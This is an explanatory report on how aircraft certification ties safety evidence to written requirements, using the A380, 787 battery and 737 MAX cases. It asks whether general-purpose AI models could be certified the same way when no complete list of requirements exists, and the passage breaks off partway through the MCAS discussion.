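# Tying AI safety evidence to requirements: the model of aircraft certification and the missing list for general-purpose AI

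## Requirements, hazards and evidence in aircraft and in general-purpose AI

In aircraft certification, a public authority checks a new aircraft design against written safety requirements before airlines may fly it. For example, the emergency lights in an airliner's cabin must keep working for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The manufacturer must produce evidence that the design meets this requirement and every other one that applies to it. Some AI policy researchers want regulators to treat general-purpose AI models in a similar way. These models, such as the ones behind chat assistants, can perform many different tasks, and companies build them into many products. Whether this method would work for AI depends largely on whether anyone can write the list of requirements.

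The lighting rule is part of the US federal regulations, which the government keeps up to date online in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). Each emergency light needs a power source that can keep it at the required brightness for at least ten minutes in the most demanding conditions possible after an emergency landing. Neighbouring paragraphs define that brightness precisely enough that two engineers should get the same answer. Readings taken every 40 inches (about a metre) along the centre line of the main aisle, at armrest height, must average at least 0.05 foot-candle (about half a lux), with no single reading below 0.01 foot-candle.

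Many people would demand of an AI developer that "the model must not cause serious harm", but no laboratory could test that demand as written. The lighting rule has a subject (the energy supply to each lighting unit), conditions (the surroundings after an emergency landing), a measure (illumination over time) and a pass mark (ten minutes at the stated level). In the demand about harm, all four are missing or too loose to use. "The model" might mean the trained network alone, a chat service that filters the network's answers, or a program that can send email from somebody's account. The demand doesn't specify who is using the model, for what, or whether that person is trying to make it misbehave. "Serious harm" could be one death, or a small error repeated to a million people, and it is unclear whether a model "causes" harm when a person acts on its advice. If "must not" means "never", no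 finite number of tests can show that a model meets the demand.

A checkable requirement needs a practical way to take the measurement as well as a figure to compare it with. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative safety objective for a developer, which counts the risk as unacceptable if the system has a probability of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The objective specifies a measure and a threshold, but at that rate one would expect a single such event in ten million years of operation, so nobody can check it by running the system and counting events. A developer would have to infer the probability from other observations, such as tests of what the system can do.

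Some aviation rules can't be checked with an instrument, though. The same part of the regulations requires "each practicable design measure" to protect occupants in a landing on water, and handholds that steady people in "moderately rough air". Under the certification procedures in the eCFR, the authority must also find, before it approves an aircraft, that no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe for its category. That is close to "must not cause serious harm". But the authority also checks the design against detailed requirements, and it is judging a kind of machine with a known job. The general clause can catch what the detailed rules missed, but it doesn't have to be the only basis for approval.

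### From hazard to argument

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. In the lighting example, the hazard is a dark cabin after a crash landing, where passengers cannot find the exits. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so a dark cabin is a greater risk on a full aircraft with a fire on board than on a nearly empty one parked at the gate. A *requirement* is a statement of what the design must do or be, and safety requirements are meant to remove a hazard or reduce its risk. *Evidence* is a record, such as a calculation, an inspection report or a test report, that helps show whether the design meets the requirement.

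An *argument* is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the conclusion. It is easy to overlook because in familiar cases it seems too obvious to write down. Suppose a report records that a battery pack kept the lights at the required level for twelve minutes. That result covers only one pack on one day. To conclude that the design meets the rule, an engineer must also accept that the tested pack matches the ones the factory will install, that the test chamber was at the most demanding temperature, and that readings in a mock-up match those in a real cabin. Any of these could be false even if every number in the report is correct. The regulations support part of this reasoning. Under the procedures in the eCFR, the applicant must determine that parts conform to the drawings, and nobody may change the article between that check and the authority's own test unless the authority allows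 it.

Whether passengers can get out depends on more than the emergency lights lasting ten minutes. For aircraft with more than 44 passenger seats, the eCFR has a separate rule that a full load of passengers and crew must be able to reach the ground within 90 seconds in a simulated emergency. Ten minutes is more than six times as long, but a crash could still tear the battery loose, so another paragraph requires the lighting components to work after the inertia forces of an emergency landing. If the fuselage breaks in two, no more than a quarter of the electric emergency lights may fail in addition to those that the break damages directly. Because smoke gathers under the ceiling, markings near the floor must show the way out when no light is visible from sources more than four feet above the aisle.

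One hazard has therefore led to several requirements, each covering a way people could be left in the dark even if the others were met. If nobody had thought of smoke, the manufacturer could have passed every test and passengers would still have been unable to see. In this report, the *completeness claim* is the claim that the listed hazards or requirements include all that matter. Test reports on individual requirements, however many there are, provide no evidence for or against it.

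### The type certificate

The procedure results in a *type certificate*, an approval of a design. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it. The FAA's *Order 8110.4C CHG 7*, which sets out the procedure for the agency's staff, defines it as the approval the agency gives when an applicant demonstrates that a product (an aircraft, engine or propeller) complies with the applicable regulations. Any interested person may apply, but in practice the applicant for an airliner is a manufacturer that can afford to design one. The certificate covers the drawings and specifications that define the design, and the limits within which crews must operate the product. To fly, an aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, as the textbook *Airworthiness* explains.

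The *certification basis* is the full list of requirements that one design must meet. Most of them are published rules, and the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* sets these as the ones in force on the date the manufacturer applies. The list also includes any special conditions, which the FAA writes for one design when the published rules do not cover a novel feature. An application for a large transport aircraft stays effective for five years, or longer if the FAA agrees at the outset that the project needs more time. If the manufacturer overruns, it must apply again or accept a later cut-off date for the rules. Engineers therefore know what they have to show for most of a project.

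A *means of compliance* is the kind of evidence that counts for a given requirement. Sometimes the rule specifies it. Under the eCFR, the applicant must normally show that an aircraft can be evacuated in 90 seconds through an actual demonstration with people. To show how an aircraft will behave in a water landing, the applicant may test scale models or compare the design with similar aircraft whose behaviour is already known, and it may calculate from buoyancy how long the aircraft will float. In other cases the applicant proposes a means of compliance and records it in its certification plan.

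Under the eCFR, the applicant must show compliance with every applicable requirement, give the FAA the means by which it did so, and sign a statement that it has complied. The FAA then examines the design and finds either that it meets the requirements or, where it falls short of one, that other factors compensate and provide an equivalent level of safety. Either way, the finding addresses a named paragraph of the regulations. Evidence organized like this is *requirement-keyed evidence*. Engineers file each item under the one named requirement it is meant to satisfy, and a compliance checklist links the items together.

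### Models, systems and applications

Aircraft engineers rarely have to ask what they are testing, but with AI the question arises immediately because the same word often refers to three different objects.

A *model* is the trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A *system* is the model plus what its developer has put around it, including instructions, filters, monitoring, access rules and connections to other software. An *application* is a system that somebody offers for a stated use, such as summarizing an airline's maintenance notes for its engineers. The application's *intended function* is that stated use, described precisely enough to test. EU law uses the term "intended purpose" for the use that a provider specifies.

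The imagined system description by Buhl and colleagues shows the difference between a model and a system fairly well. Part of it concerns the model, a network with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and includes details of its training data and the computation used to train it. Other parts concern the system, which anyone with a free account can access over the internet, and which includes an AI monitor that flags suspected violations of the usage policy to a member of staff. The description doesn't include a stated use. Buhl and colleagues expect that such systems will often be deployed where many users can do open-ended things. They also distinguish the organizations that train these systems from the downstream developers who build products on them, so the people who know most about the model may know little about what it will eventually be used for.

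This openness is deliberate. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most capable models on the pattern of aircraft certification, defines general capability using the idea of a "foundation model", which developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many later tasks. In late 2026, a single general-purpose model can write and correct software, draft a contract and interpret a photograph. When a developer connects it to tools as an *agent*, it can also work through a task with many steps and act on the results without a person approving each one. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, included large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at its AI conference in September. It also said that various kinds of AI were already being explored for assisting aircrew and air traffic controllers and for predicting maintenance needs.

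Once a use is stated, it becomes possible to write a requirement of the familiar kind. For the maintenance summaries, the hazard is that a summary leaves out a crack that a mechanic reported. A requirement might be that, when the system summarises 1,000 test notes that each report a safety-critical defect, at least 999 of the summaries mention the defect. This has a subject, a condition, a measure and a pass mark. One could dispute the figure, or doubt that the test notes resemble real ones, but there is a specific requirement to dispute. If a student uses the same model to revise for an examination, the hazards are quite different. Before anyone has chosen a use for the model, it is hard to say which of these hazards belong on the list.

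EASA suggests that aviation authorities start by asking what high-level task a system should support, what its intended operational domain is (the set of conditions in which it should work), and what it should not be used for. The agency wants evidence that the system performs its intended function safely and reliably within that domain. But it warns that the behaviour of a system that learns from data may be difficult to describe fully by breaking high-level requirements down into detailed ones, as engineers do for conventional systems. Stating the intended use makes it much easier to start a list of requirements, but does not guarantee that the list can be completed.

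Aviation also certifies general components, which may offer a partial precedent for certifying a general-purpose model. An engine can have its own type certificate, and the certificate holder can then obtain approval to install the engine on certificated aircraft. Under the eCFR, an application for an engine certificate must include a description of the engine's design features, operating characteristics and proposed operating limitations. An engine maker can supply this description because an engine does the same job on any aircraft. It is much less clear what the corresponding description of a general-purpose model would contain.

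### Where the list runs out

The proposal in *Certified Safe* keeps the vocabulary of aviation. While a developer trains a large model under monitoring, the regulator would write a certification basis of line-item requirements, and the developer would plan a set of experiments to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results against the list. In aviation most of the list exists before a project starts, whereas here the regulator would write it during training. *Certified Safe* names the need for a "demonstrable, specific, and comprehensive list of requirements" as one of the proposal's major challenges.

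Those qualities are hard to combine. The ten-minute rule is demonstrable and specific because it is narrow, whereas "the model must not cause serious harm" covers nearly everything because it omits the details a tester would need. A developer can write narrow requirements for an AI system, as with the maintenance notes, and collect good evidence for each, but must then explain why those requirements are together enough for safety. This is the completeness claim again, and for an airliner it relies on a long-settled idea of what the aircraft is for.

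For general-purpose AI, developers and researchers have turned to other tools, including published classifications of risk, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards, and safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. How much of the safety evidence for a general-purpose AI system can a developer tie to specific requirements, and what can replace the list of requirements where it is incomplete?

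## How each piece of airliner evidence is tied to a rule

In an airliner project, a table called the *compliance checklist* ties the evidence to the requirements. It has a row for every requirement in the certification basis. Each row records how the manufacturer will show that the design meets the requirement, and which document contains the proof. The FAA now prefers the name "compliance listing", but its *Applicant's Showing of Compliance and Certifying Statement of Compliance* (2011), a guide for manufacturers, explains that the two are the same. The manufacturer draws up the table early, when most of the proof doesn't exist yet, and submits the finished version before the FAA issues the type certificate.

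### From application to certificate

A project starts with an application. In Europe, EASA asks for a description of the aircraft, its intended use and the kinds of operation the manufacturer wants approved, such as flying above 41,000 feet or landing on unpaved runways. These operations help determine which requirements apply. Under eCFR's *Part 25*, the US standards for large airliners, the icing requirements for performance and handling apply only if the manufacturer wants approval to fly in icing conditions.

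Some projects run late and need a new application date. Airbus's A380, a double-deck airliner, was one of them. According to an FAA notice, Airbus moved its application date to 20 December 1999 and asked to keep the seven-year period the agency had already approved. The FAA reviewed the certification basis and decided that the new date required no changes to it. *Over in a Flash* (Rosenkrans, 2007) dates the certificate to 12 December 2006, eight days before the seven years ran out.

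The certification plan, which EASA calls a certification programme, details each proposed means of compliance. For a test, it describes what the engineers will test, where, and under what conditions. For a calculation, it identifies the software version and the assumptions. The manufacturer must also identify any method that is new to the company, because EASA considers mistakes more likely to go unnoticed in unfamiliar work.

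European projects use ten standard codes to label the means of compliance. The UK regulator, the CAA, uses the same codes, as its *Appendix A to AMC 21.A.15(b) Means of compliance codes* shows.

| Code | Means of compliance | Documents produced |
|---|---|---|
| MC0 | Compliance statement, reference to design data, choice of methods, definitions | Design data, recorded statements |
| MC1 | Design review | Descriptions, drawings |
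| MC2 | Calculation or analysis | Substantiation reports |
| MC3 | Safety assessment | Safety analysis |
| MC4 | Laboratory tests | Test programmes, reports and interpretations |
| MC5 | Ground tests on the product | Test programmes, reports and interpretations |
| MC6 | Flight tests | Test programmes, reports and interpretations |
| MC7 | Design inspection or audit | Inspection or audit reports |
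| MC8 | Simulation | Test programmes, reports and interpretations |
| MC9 | Equipment qualification | Depends on which of the other means it uses |

An MC0 row may need only a signed sentence that points to a drawing. For MC3, engineers work out how systems can fail and how serious the consequences would be, partly through functional hazard assessment. MC9 covers a single piece of equipment, such as a battery, and can include any of the other means.

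Once the authority has accepted the plan, the engineers produce the evidence. Before a certification test, they write a test plan with the procedure and the pass-fail criteria. They also justify any differences between the test article and the drawings, because EASA is concerned about test articles that perform better than the real design or hide a way it could fail. Each finished document should identify the requirement it addresses and contain the supporting data and an authorized signature. A reader can therefore trace a row to its report and back.

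In regulators' terms, the manufacturer *shows* compliance and the authority *finds* it. ARSA's *Part 21* (2024), a trade association's training document, reproduces the US rule. A manufacturer is "entitled to a type certificate" if it submits the type design and the necessary test reports and computations, and the FAA makes the required findings. The FAA can authorize people called *designees* to approve individual reports on its behalf, but a designee cannot sign the final statement of compliance. Someone with authority over the project must sign it for the manufacturer, and US rules against falsification apply to that statement.

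### Three rows of a checklist

The rows below are for an imagined airliner with two engines and 180 passenger seats. The paragraphs and pass criteria come from the US rules, and the codes are the European ones. The means of compliance for the climb and the lights are plausible choices, and another manufacturer might agree on a different mix with its authority.

| Paragraph | Pass criterion | Means of compliance | Document |
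|---|---|---|---|
| 25.111(c)(3)(i), take-off path | With one engine out, an available climb gradient of at least 1.2% at every point from 400 feet to the end of the take-off path | MC6, flight tests; MC2, calculation for conditions not flown | Flight-test report; substantiation report |
| 25.812(i), emergency lighting | Required brightness for at least 10 minutes in the critical conditions after an emergency landing | MC4, laboratory test of the power supply; MC5, brightness readings in the cabin | Laboratory test report; ground-test report |
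| 25.803(c), emergency evacuation | All 180 passengers and the crew on the ground within 90 seconds | MC5, full-scale demonstration | Test programme and test report |

A climb gradient of 1.2% means gaining 12 metres of height for every kilometre flown. The gradient an aircraft can achieve is roughly its thrust minus its drag, divided by its weight. If this airliner has a mass of 70 tonnes, it weighs about 687 kilonewtons, so the thrust from its one working engine must exceed the drag by at least 8.2 kilonewtons (0.012 × 687).

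This row covers more conditions than anyone could test in flight. The manufacturer must determine the take-off path for each weight, altitude and temperature within the aircraft's limits. The eCFR allows calculations that are based on test results and as accurate as those results, so the manufacturer can fly a selection of conditions and calculate the rest. If the aircraft falls short of the required 1.2% on a hot day, the manufacturer may be able to avoid a redesign by setting a lower maximum weight for hot days, at which the aircraft meets the requirement.

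The lighting row is easier because a laboratory can reproduce the critical temperature. But paragraph 25.812 contains many requirements, and some need a different kind of evidence. For example, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires the letters on exit signs in an aircraft this size to be at least an inch and a half high. A drawing could show compliance, so the code for that requirement's row would be MC1.

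An evacuation depends on how people behave, so the rules define the test conditions in detail. CustomsMobile's *Appendix J to Part 25*, a copy of the US test procedure, specifies near-darkness outside and passengers in normal health. At least 40% of them must be female and at least 35% over 50. Some passengers carry life-size dolls in place of infants, and bags and blankets lie in the aisles. The manufacturer may not rehearse the demonstration or tell anyone on board which exits will open, and it may use only one exit from each pair. Timing stops when the last person reaches the ground.

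### The A380 demonstration

Airbus ran this test with the A380 in a hangar in Hamburg on 26 March 2006. The 853 passengers, 18 cabin crew and two pilots used eight of the sixteen doors, and all 873 were on the ground after 78 seconds. Rosenkrans gives unofficial timings taken from infrared video. The doors began to open about five seconds after the signal, and the first people were on the slides after 10 to 13 seconds. To meet the 90-second limit, an average of 1.2 people per second had to leave through each door (873 ÷ 8 ÷ 90). About 1.3 people per second left through the slowest door.

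The demonstration also limited the aircraft to 853 passengers, the number Airbus had tested with. The rules allow 110 seats for each pair of doors of this type, which would allow 880 seats for eight pairs, but Airbus would need another demonstration to raise the maximum above 853.

Thirty-three passengers were injured in the test, including one who broke a thigh bone. Crowding on an overwing slide pushed its inflated barrier down and outward for about 17 seconds, and around half a dozen people appeared to lose their balance or fall onto the slide. Airbus later reinforced the barrier. None of this affected the 90-second criterion, which measures only time. But before the test, FlightGlobal's *Airbus confident of safely evacuating over 750 people during full-scale test* had reported Airbus as saying that regulators could refuse the raw numerical result if they were unhappy with anything they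 saw. Both authorities accepted the result, according to *A380 successful evacuation trial* (2006).

The 78-second result is good evidence for the row, but weaker evidence about a real accident. Kieran Daly, who took part, wrote that half of the volunteers were Airbus staff and half were members of local gyms, so they were probably fitter than most passengers. There was also no fire or smoke. On the other hand, he noted that no airline planned to carry nearly as many as 853 people. *Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification* records that the FAA set the time limit at 120 seconds in 1965 and cut it to 90 in 1967 because, the agency said, slides had improved, so the limit is not simply an estimate of how long people have to escape. The test may be most useful as a common standard, since every manufacturer faces the same conditions.

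The US rule allows a combination of analysis and testing instead of a full demonstration, if the FAA finds that the combination would provide equivalent data. Airbus's safety director for the A380, Francis Guimera, opposed using simulation alone. He told a safety seminar that the software could not yet reproduce how a crew anticipates bottlenecks at the top of the slides.

### Why file evidence by requirement?

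The checklist's most obvious advantage is that it shows where evidence is missing. If a manufacturer had thousands of excellent reports but none on the emergency lights, someone reading the reports could easily miss the omission, whereas the checklist would have an empty cell in the lighting row. EASA also expects the manufacturer to show that its planned work covers every element of the certification basis, and suggests adding a column to the table for this.

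Another advantage is that engineers know the pass mark before the test. If the A380 evacuation had taken 94 seconds, Airbus could not have decided that this was fast enough for such a large aircraft. EASA also wants manufacturers to classify each test in advance as a development test or a certification test. Failures in development tests are a normal part of learning about a design. With EASA's agreement, a manufacturer can later count a development test as certification evidence if it met the same conditions as a certification test. That leaves some room to pick favourable results, although EASA advises manufacturers to tell it beforehand if they may want to use a development test this way.

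Rows also make it possible to divide the work. The lighting engineers don't need to understand climb performance, and the authority can decide how closely to check each group of rows. EASA first estimates how likely the manufacturer is to have missed a non-compliance, based on its record and whether the work is novel or complex. It then considers how serious a non-compliance would be and assigns a risk class from 1 to 4. If a company has a strong record and the work is neither novel nor complex, the work is Class 1, and EASA normally checks none of the compliance data, even where a failure could contribute to a catastrophe. If the same company does such critical work and it is both novel and complex, the work is Class 3, and EASA typically reviews much of the data and attends some of the tests. The same work from a company without a known record would be Class 4.

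The authority therefore relies heavily on the manufacturer, although it keeps the right to inspect anything. For the A380, EASA headed a team of just 42 certification specialists. I think delegating this much would be much harder if the specialists and the manufacturer did not share a precise list of what each report had to prove.

Finally, the checklist helps engineers work out which evidence a design change affects. The reinforced slide barrier on the A380 would be a reason to recheck the rows on slides and evacuation, but probably not the one on climb performance. EASA's guidance is to compare the final design with the one the engineers tested, and to repeat the test if its results no longer hold. For a small change, old evidence may be enough. For example, the eCFR lets a manufacturer justify minor changes to landing gear through analysis based on earlier tests of the same basic system.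 But under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate if a change is so extensive that the authority would have to investigate compliance almost from scratch.

### Three assumptions

The checklist can support a claim that the aircraft is safe only if three assumptions hold.

*Assumption 1: the list is complete.* A missing row is harder to notice than an empty one. EASA accepts in its guidance that an aircraft can comply fully and still have safety problems, and that one reason may be a risk the certification basis did not properly address. The manufacturer must therefore also declare that it has identified no unsafe feature, but this covers only what its engineers have noticed. Authorities can add special conditions for novel features, as they did for the stairs between the A380's decks, but only after someone recognizes that a feature needs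 them.

The second assumption is that evidence can settle each row. This is reasonable for the lights, where people can agree on what the instruments show. It is less secure for paragraph 25.601, which prohibits design features that experience has shown to be hazardous or unreliable. The rule, as reproduced in Chan Robles' *14 C.F.R. Subpart D*, requires tests to establish the suitability of each "questionable" detail, but engineers still have to judge which details are questionable. EASA treats requirements with words like "suitable" as complex to demonstrate, which can lead it to check them more closely. Even a clear number may measure the wrong thing. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Gone in 90 seconds* urges authorities to consider possible shortfalls in the evacuation criteria and points out that both exits of a pair may be unavailable in a real evacuation.

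The third assumption is that an aircraft that satisfies every row is safe. Each row has its own test conditions, and an accident can combine them. The evacuation demonstration takes place with the aircraft in its normal attitude on its landing gear. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) separately requires emergency means for rapid evacuation with the gear retracted, considering that the aircraft may be on fire. An aircraft can meet both requirements without anyone having timed a full load of passengers leaving it while it is on its belly and burning.

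Some aviation checks go beyond individual rows. A safety assessment can examine how failures in different systems combine. EASA also requires an airliner to fly at least 150 hours to check that it works reliably as a whole, or 300 hours if its turbine engines are of a type not previously used in a certificated aircraft. These flights cover the variety of uses likely in routine service, with some simulated abnormal conditions, so they can reveal problems that no row covers. But a busy airliner flies 300 hours in about a month, and a rare combination of failures is unlikely to turn up in that time.

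## How aviation adds requirements for hazards its rules did not foresee

Airworthiness rules can cover only the hazards their writers know about or can imagine, so a new power source or control function may have no suitable rule. US regulations therefore give the FAA several ways to add to a design's certification basis, and engineers have a procedure for deriving requirements that no regulation states. But hazards can still get through, as they did with the Boeing 787's battery and a flight-control function on the 737 MAX.

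### Filling a gap for one design

The special conditions that the FAA writes for a novel feature count as regulations, even though each covers only one design, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *What is a special condition?*. Under eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, they must establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. The FAA doesn't have to decide from first principles how safe a new kind of battery should be, because it can use its rules for older kinds as a benchmark.

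The 787 went through this process, as the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). Boeing told the FAA in September 2004 that it intended to use lithium-ion batteries. The FAA reviewed its battery rules and found that they did not sufficiently address several ways these batteries can fail. In a March 2006 paper, it noted that makers of mobile phones and electric vehicles had already had safety problems with them, and warned that they were much more prone than older types to *thermal runaway*, a self-sustaining rise in temperature and pressure. The FAA proposed nine requirements in April 2007 and issued the final versions that September. The certification basis for the 787, which the FAA certified in 2011, also included special conditions on 13 other subjects.

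If a design falls short of an existing rule, the FAA can instead make an *equivalent-safety finding*. The manufacturer must certify that other factors compensate for the shortfall, and the FAA must agree (federal statute, reproduced by OpenJurist).

These findings can also let a manufacturer use a newer method before the FAA has changed its rules. In 2002, for example, an advisory committee recommended changes to the FAA's rule on system safety and the accompanying guidance. The FAA announced in 2003 that manufacturers could use the recommended changes by requesting an equivalent-safety finding. Boeing used a draft of the guidance for the 787, although the FAA did not amend the rule until 2024.

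Even if a design meets every rule and special condition, the FAA must still find that the aircraft has no unsafe feature. The wording for some other aircraft is more explicit about use. In the eCFR, a small "primary category" aircraft must have no feature that makes it unsafe for its intended use. A crop sprayer in the "restricted" category must be safe when flown under the limitations prescribed for that use. A characteristic acceptable in an aircraft flying over empty fields may be unacceptable in one carrying 180 passengers.

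No list of tests could show that an aircraft fully meets this final requirement, because the unsafe feature might be one that nobody has thought to test. The requirement lets the FAA refuse a certificate, but does little to help its specialists notice the danger. The FAA had to find that the 787 had no unsafe feature before certifying it in August 2011, and a battery on one of the aircraft caught fire 16 months later.

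### Rules for new kinds of aircraft

Some aircraft have so many novel features that adding a few special conditions to an existing rulebook makes little sense. Under the eCFR, the FAA can treat gliders, airships and other nonconventional aircraft as special classes. It can then apply suitable requirements from the standards for aeroplanes, helicopters, balloons, engines and propellers, or other criteria that it finds provide an equivalent level of safety.

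The FAA used this route for Joby Aviation's JAS4-1, an electric air taxi for a pilot and four passengers. Six propellers lift it vertically like a helicopter, then tilt forward so that its wing can carry it like an aeroplane. The FAA first planned to certify it under the rules for small aeroplanes, with special conditions, but changed its approach in 2022. It published proposed criteria for public comment that November and final criteria in March 2024.

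Much of the text came from existing rules, but the FAA had to rethink some basic concepts, such as *stall speed*, the speed below which an aeroplane's wing no longer produces enough lift to keep it flying. This speed is of limited use for an aircraft that can hover, so Joby must instead determine a minimum safe speed for each condition in normal operation. The criteria distinguish flight on the propellers' thrust, flight on the wing, and the transition between them. The FAA could write these requirements because it knew what the aircraft was for and how it would fly, even though the combination was new.

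A different approach is to write the standing rules more broadly. The FAA did this in December 2016, when it published a rewrite of Part 23, its regulations for small aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats. The old version required a typical single-engine aeroplane that had spun for one turn or three seconds, whichever took longer, to recover within one more turn. The new version requires that such an aeroplane not tend to depart inadvertently from controlled flight.

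The new requirement can cover both designs that prevent a spin and designs that recover from one. But an engineer can't test whether an aircraft meets it without knowing which manoeuvres to fly or what counts as a "tendency". Manufacturers therefore need a means of compliance that the FAA has accepted, such as a consensus standard from the industry body ASTM International. The regulation can remain broad while engineers update the standards, and a manufacturer with an unusual design can propose another method. This makes the rules easier to keep up to date, but somebody still has to write the details that make a requirement testable.

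### Deriving requirements from functions

Special conditions depend on someone noticing that a feature is novel. The *system safety assessment* is more systematic. Paragraph 25.1309 of the airliner rules covers equipment and systems, and the NTSB describes safety assessments as a primary means of compliance for systems critical to safe flight. The manufacturer performs the assessment and the FAA reviews it.

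The safety assessment begins with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list what each system should do, how each function could be lost or go wrong, and how serious the result would be. They grade each *failure condition* by its seriousness, and the grade determines how rare it must be. The NTSB's investigation of the 787 gives the definitions and targets for the top two grades in the table. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), written after the 737 MAX accidents, describes the effects of a "major" failure, and the target for that grade comes from the FAA's guidance. Less serious failures are graded "minor".

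| Grade | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft and multiple deaths | 1 in 1 billion (10⁻⁹) |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins, with serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
| Major | Less control or redundancy, or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |

The target of one in a billion depends on a guess about how long the list of hazards is. According to EASA's guidance, serious accidents had historically occurred about once per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore wanted all such failures together to cause no more than one serious accident in 10 million flight hours. They assumed, arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing the allowance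 equally among these conditions gives each a limit of one in a billion flight hours.

The wheel brakes of an imagined airliner mainly slow it on the ground, but they also help to steer it and keep it still when parked. Engineers ask what would happen if the brakes did not work at all, worked on one side only, or came on when nobody had applied them. They repeat these questions for each phase of flight, since brakes that come on by themselves are much less dangerous during taxiing than just before take-off.

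Suppose an aircraft's brakes fail completely. If the crew knows before landing, it can choose a long runway and ask for fire engines, so engineers might grade the failure as hazardous. If the crew discovers the failure only after touching down on a short runway, the aircraft could run off the end at high speed. Engineers grade this case as catastrophic, and the target is at most one such failure per billion flight hours.

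They must then check whether the design meets the target. Suppose two hydraulic systems power the brakes, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both on the same flight is 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸). If we cautiously assume that the crew gets no warning, this is ten times the target.

The engineers therefore add a tank of stored pressure as an emergency supply. It also fails about once in 10,000 hours, but nobody notices until a mechanic checks it. If mechanics check it every 500 hours, the average time since the last check is 250 hours, so the chance that the tank has already failed is about 2.5% (250 ÷ 10,000). The probability of losing all three supplies is then about 1 in 4 billion (10⁻⁸ × 0.025 = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰), which meets the target.

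This calculation leads to several *derived requirements*, which come from the analysis and not directly from a higher-level rule. For instance, mechanics must check the tank at least every 500 hours, and the failure rates of the hydraulic systems must be no higher than the engineers assumed. The three supplies must also be independent. If a bursting tyre could cut all their pipes, and this happened once in 10 million flight hours, the probability of losing the brakes would be at least 100 times the target. The pipes must therefore follow separate routes. In any case, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is.

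To find such problems, engineers also use a *fault tree*, which works backwards from a failure condition to its possible causes. A *failure modes and effects analysis* works forwards, from the failure of each component to its consequences. Using both makes engineers more likely to catch something they missed at first. But they can only calculate the probability of a failure they have included, and the result depends on their assumptions about how components and people behave.

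### The 787 battery

The special conditions for the 787 covered thermal runaway. The second required that the batteries "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure" (quoted in NTSB, 2014). Boeing's functional hazard assessment also covered fire, classifying a battery that vented smoke and fire as catastrophic and one that vented smoke without fire as hazardous.

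According to the NTSB, Boeing erred in analyzing the possible causes. Boeing identified overcharging as the only known failure that could lead to venting with fire, so it derived strict requirements to prevent overcharging. It recognized that a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight cells could make that cell release smoke, but assumed that thermal runaway would not spread to other cells.

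This assumption rested largely on one test. In November 2006, the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through a cell to cause a short circuit. The cell vented smoke, and its neighbours got warmer but did not vent. GS Yuasa did not repeat the test or run it at the battery's maximum operating temperature of 158°F (70°C). It used a development battery that differed from the final design and was not electrically grounded as it would be in the aircraft. When investigators later performed a nail test at the maximum temperature, thermal runaway spread to every cell.

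Boeing estimated that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. It based the estimate on around 14,000 industrial cells of a similar design, none of which had vented. The NTSB considered the statistical method consistent with industry practice, but found no documented analysis comparing the industrial cells' working conditions with those in an airliner, such as changes in altitude.

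On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire on a 787 parked at Boston's airport. Nine days later, another vented during a flight in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. At Boeing's predicted rate of one event per 10 million flight hours, the expected number of events in that time was about 0.005. If the prediction had been right and the events were independent, the chance of two or more would have been about 1 in 74,000.

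The Japan Transport Safety Board reached a similar conclusion with slightly later figures. JTSB (2014) counted three cases of cells overheating in less than 250,000 flight hours and judged the failure rate calculation "probably inappropriate". It also noted that the fault tree it received contained no assessment of the risk of heat spreading between cells.

The NTSB found that Boeing and the FAA had no agreed document tracing each special condition to the relevant hazards, assumptions, design requirements and test results. With such a document, the engineers would probably have noticed that they had no test of the battery with a cell in thermal runaway. Both organizations also interpreted the second special condition narrowly. According to the NTSB, their representatives testified at a hearing that they had considered it relevant only to failures that led to venting with smoke and fire.

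Boeing improved the insulation between the cells and took other steps to prevent short circuits. It also put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to the outside, meant to protect the aircraft even if the whole battery went into thermal runaway. This protection did not depend on making a better prediction, and the special conditions had not required it. Japan's civil aviation authority, JCAB, later investigated a battery event on a parked 787 with the new enclosure and found no damage next to the enclosure.

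### The 737 MAX

On the 737 MAX, the critical error was in judging how severe a failure would be. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It relied on a sensor that measured the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too large while a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. The NTSB explains that the pilots could reverse this with switches, but MCAS would act again after five seconds if the measured angle was still too large.

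The NTSB found that Boeing's functional hazard assessment included MCAS activating when it should not. Boeing graded this failure condition as "major", two levels below catastrophic. It reasoned that pilots would notice the movement and could keep the aircraft level with the control column. It also expected them to recognize a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer and follow the existing procedure.

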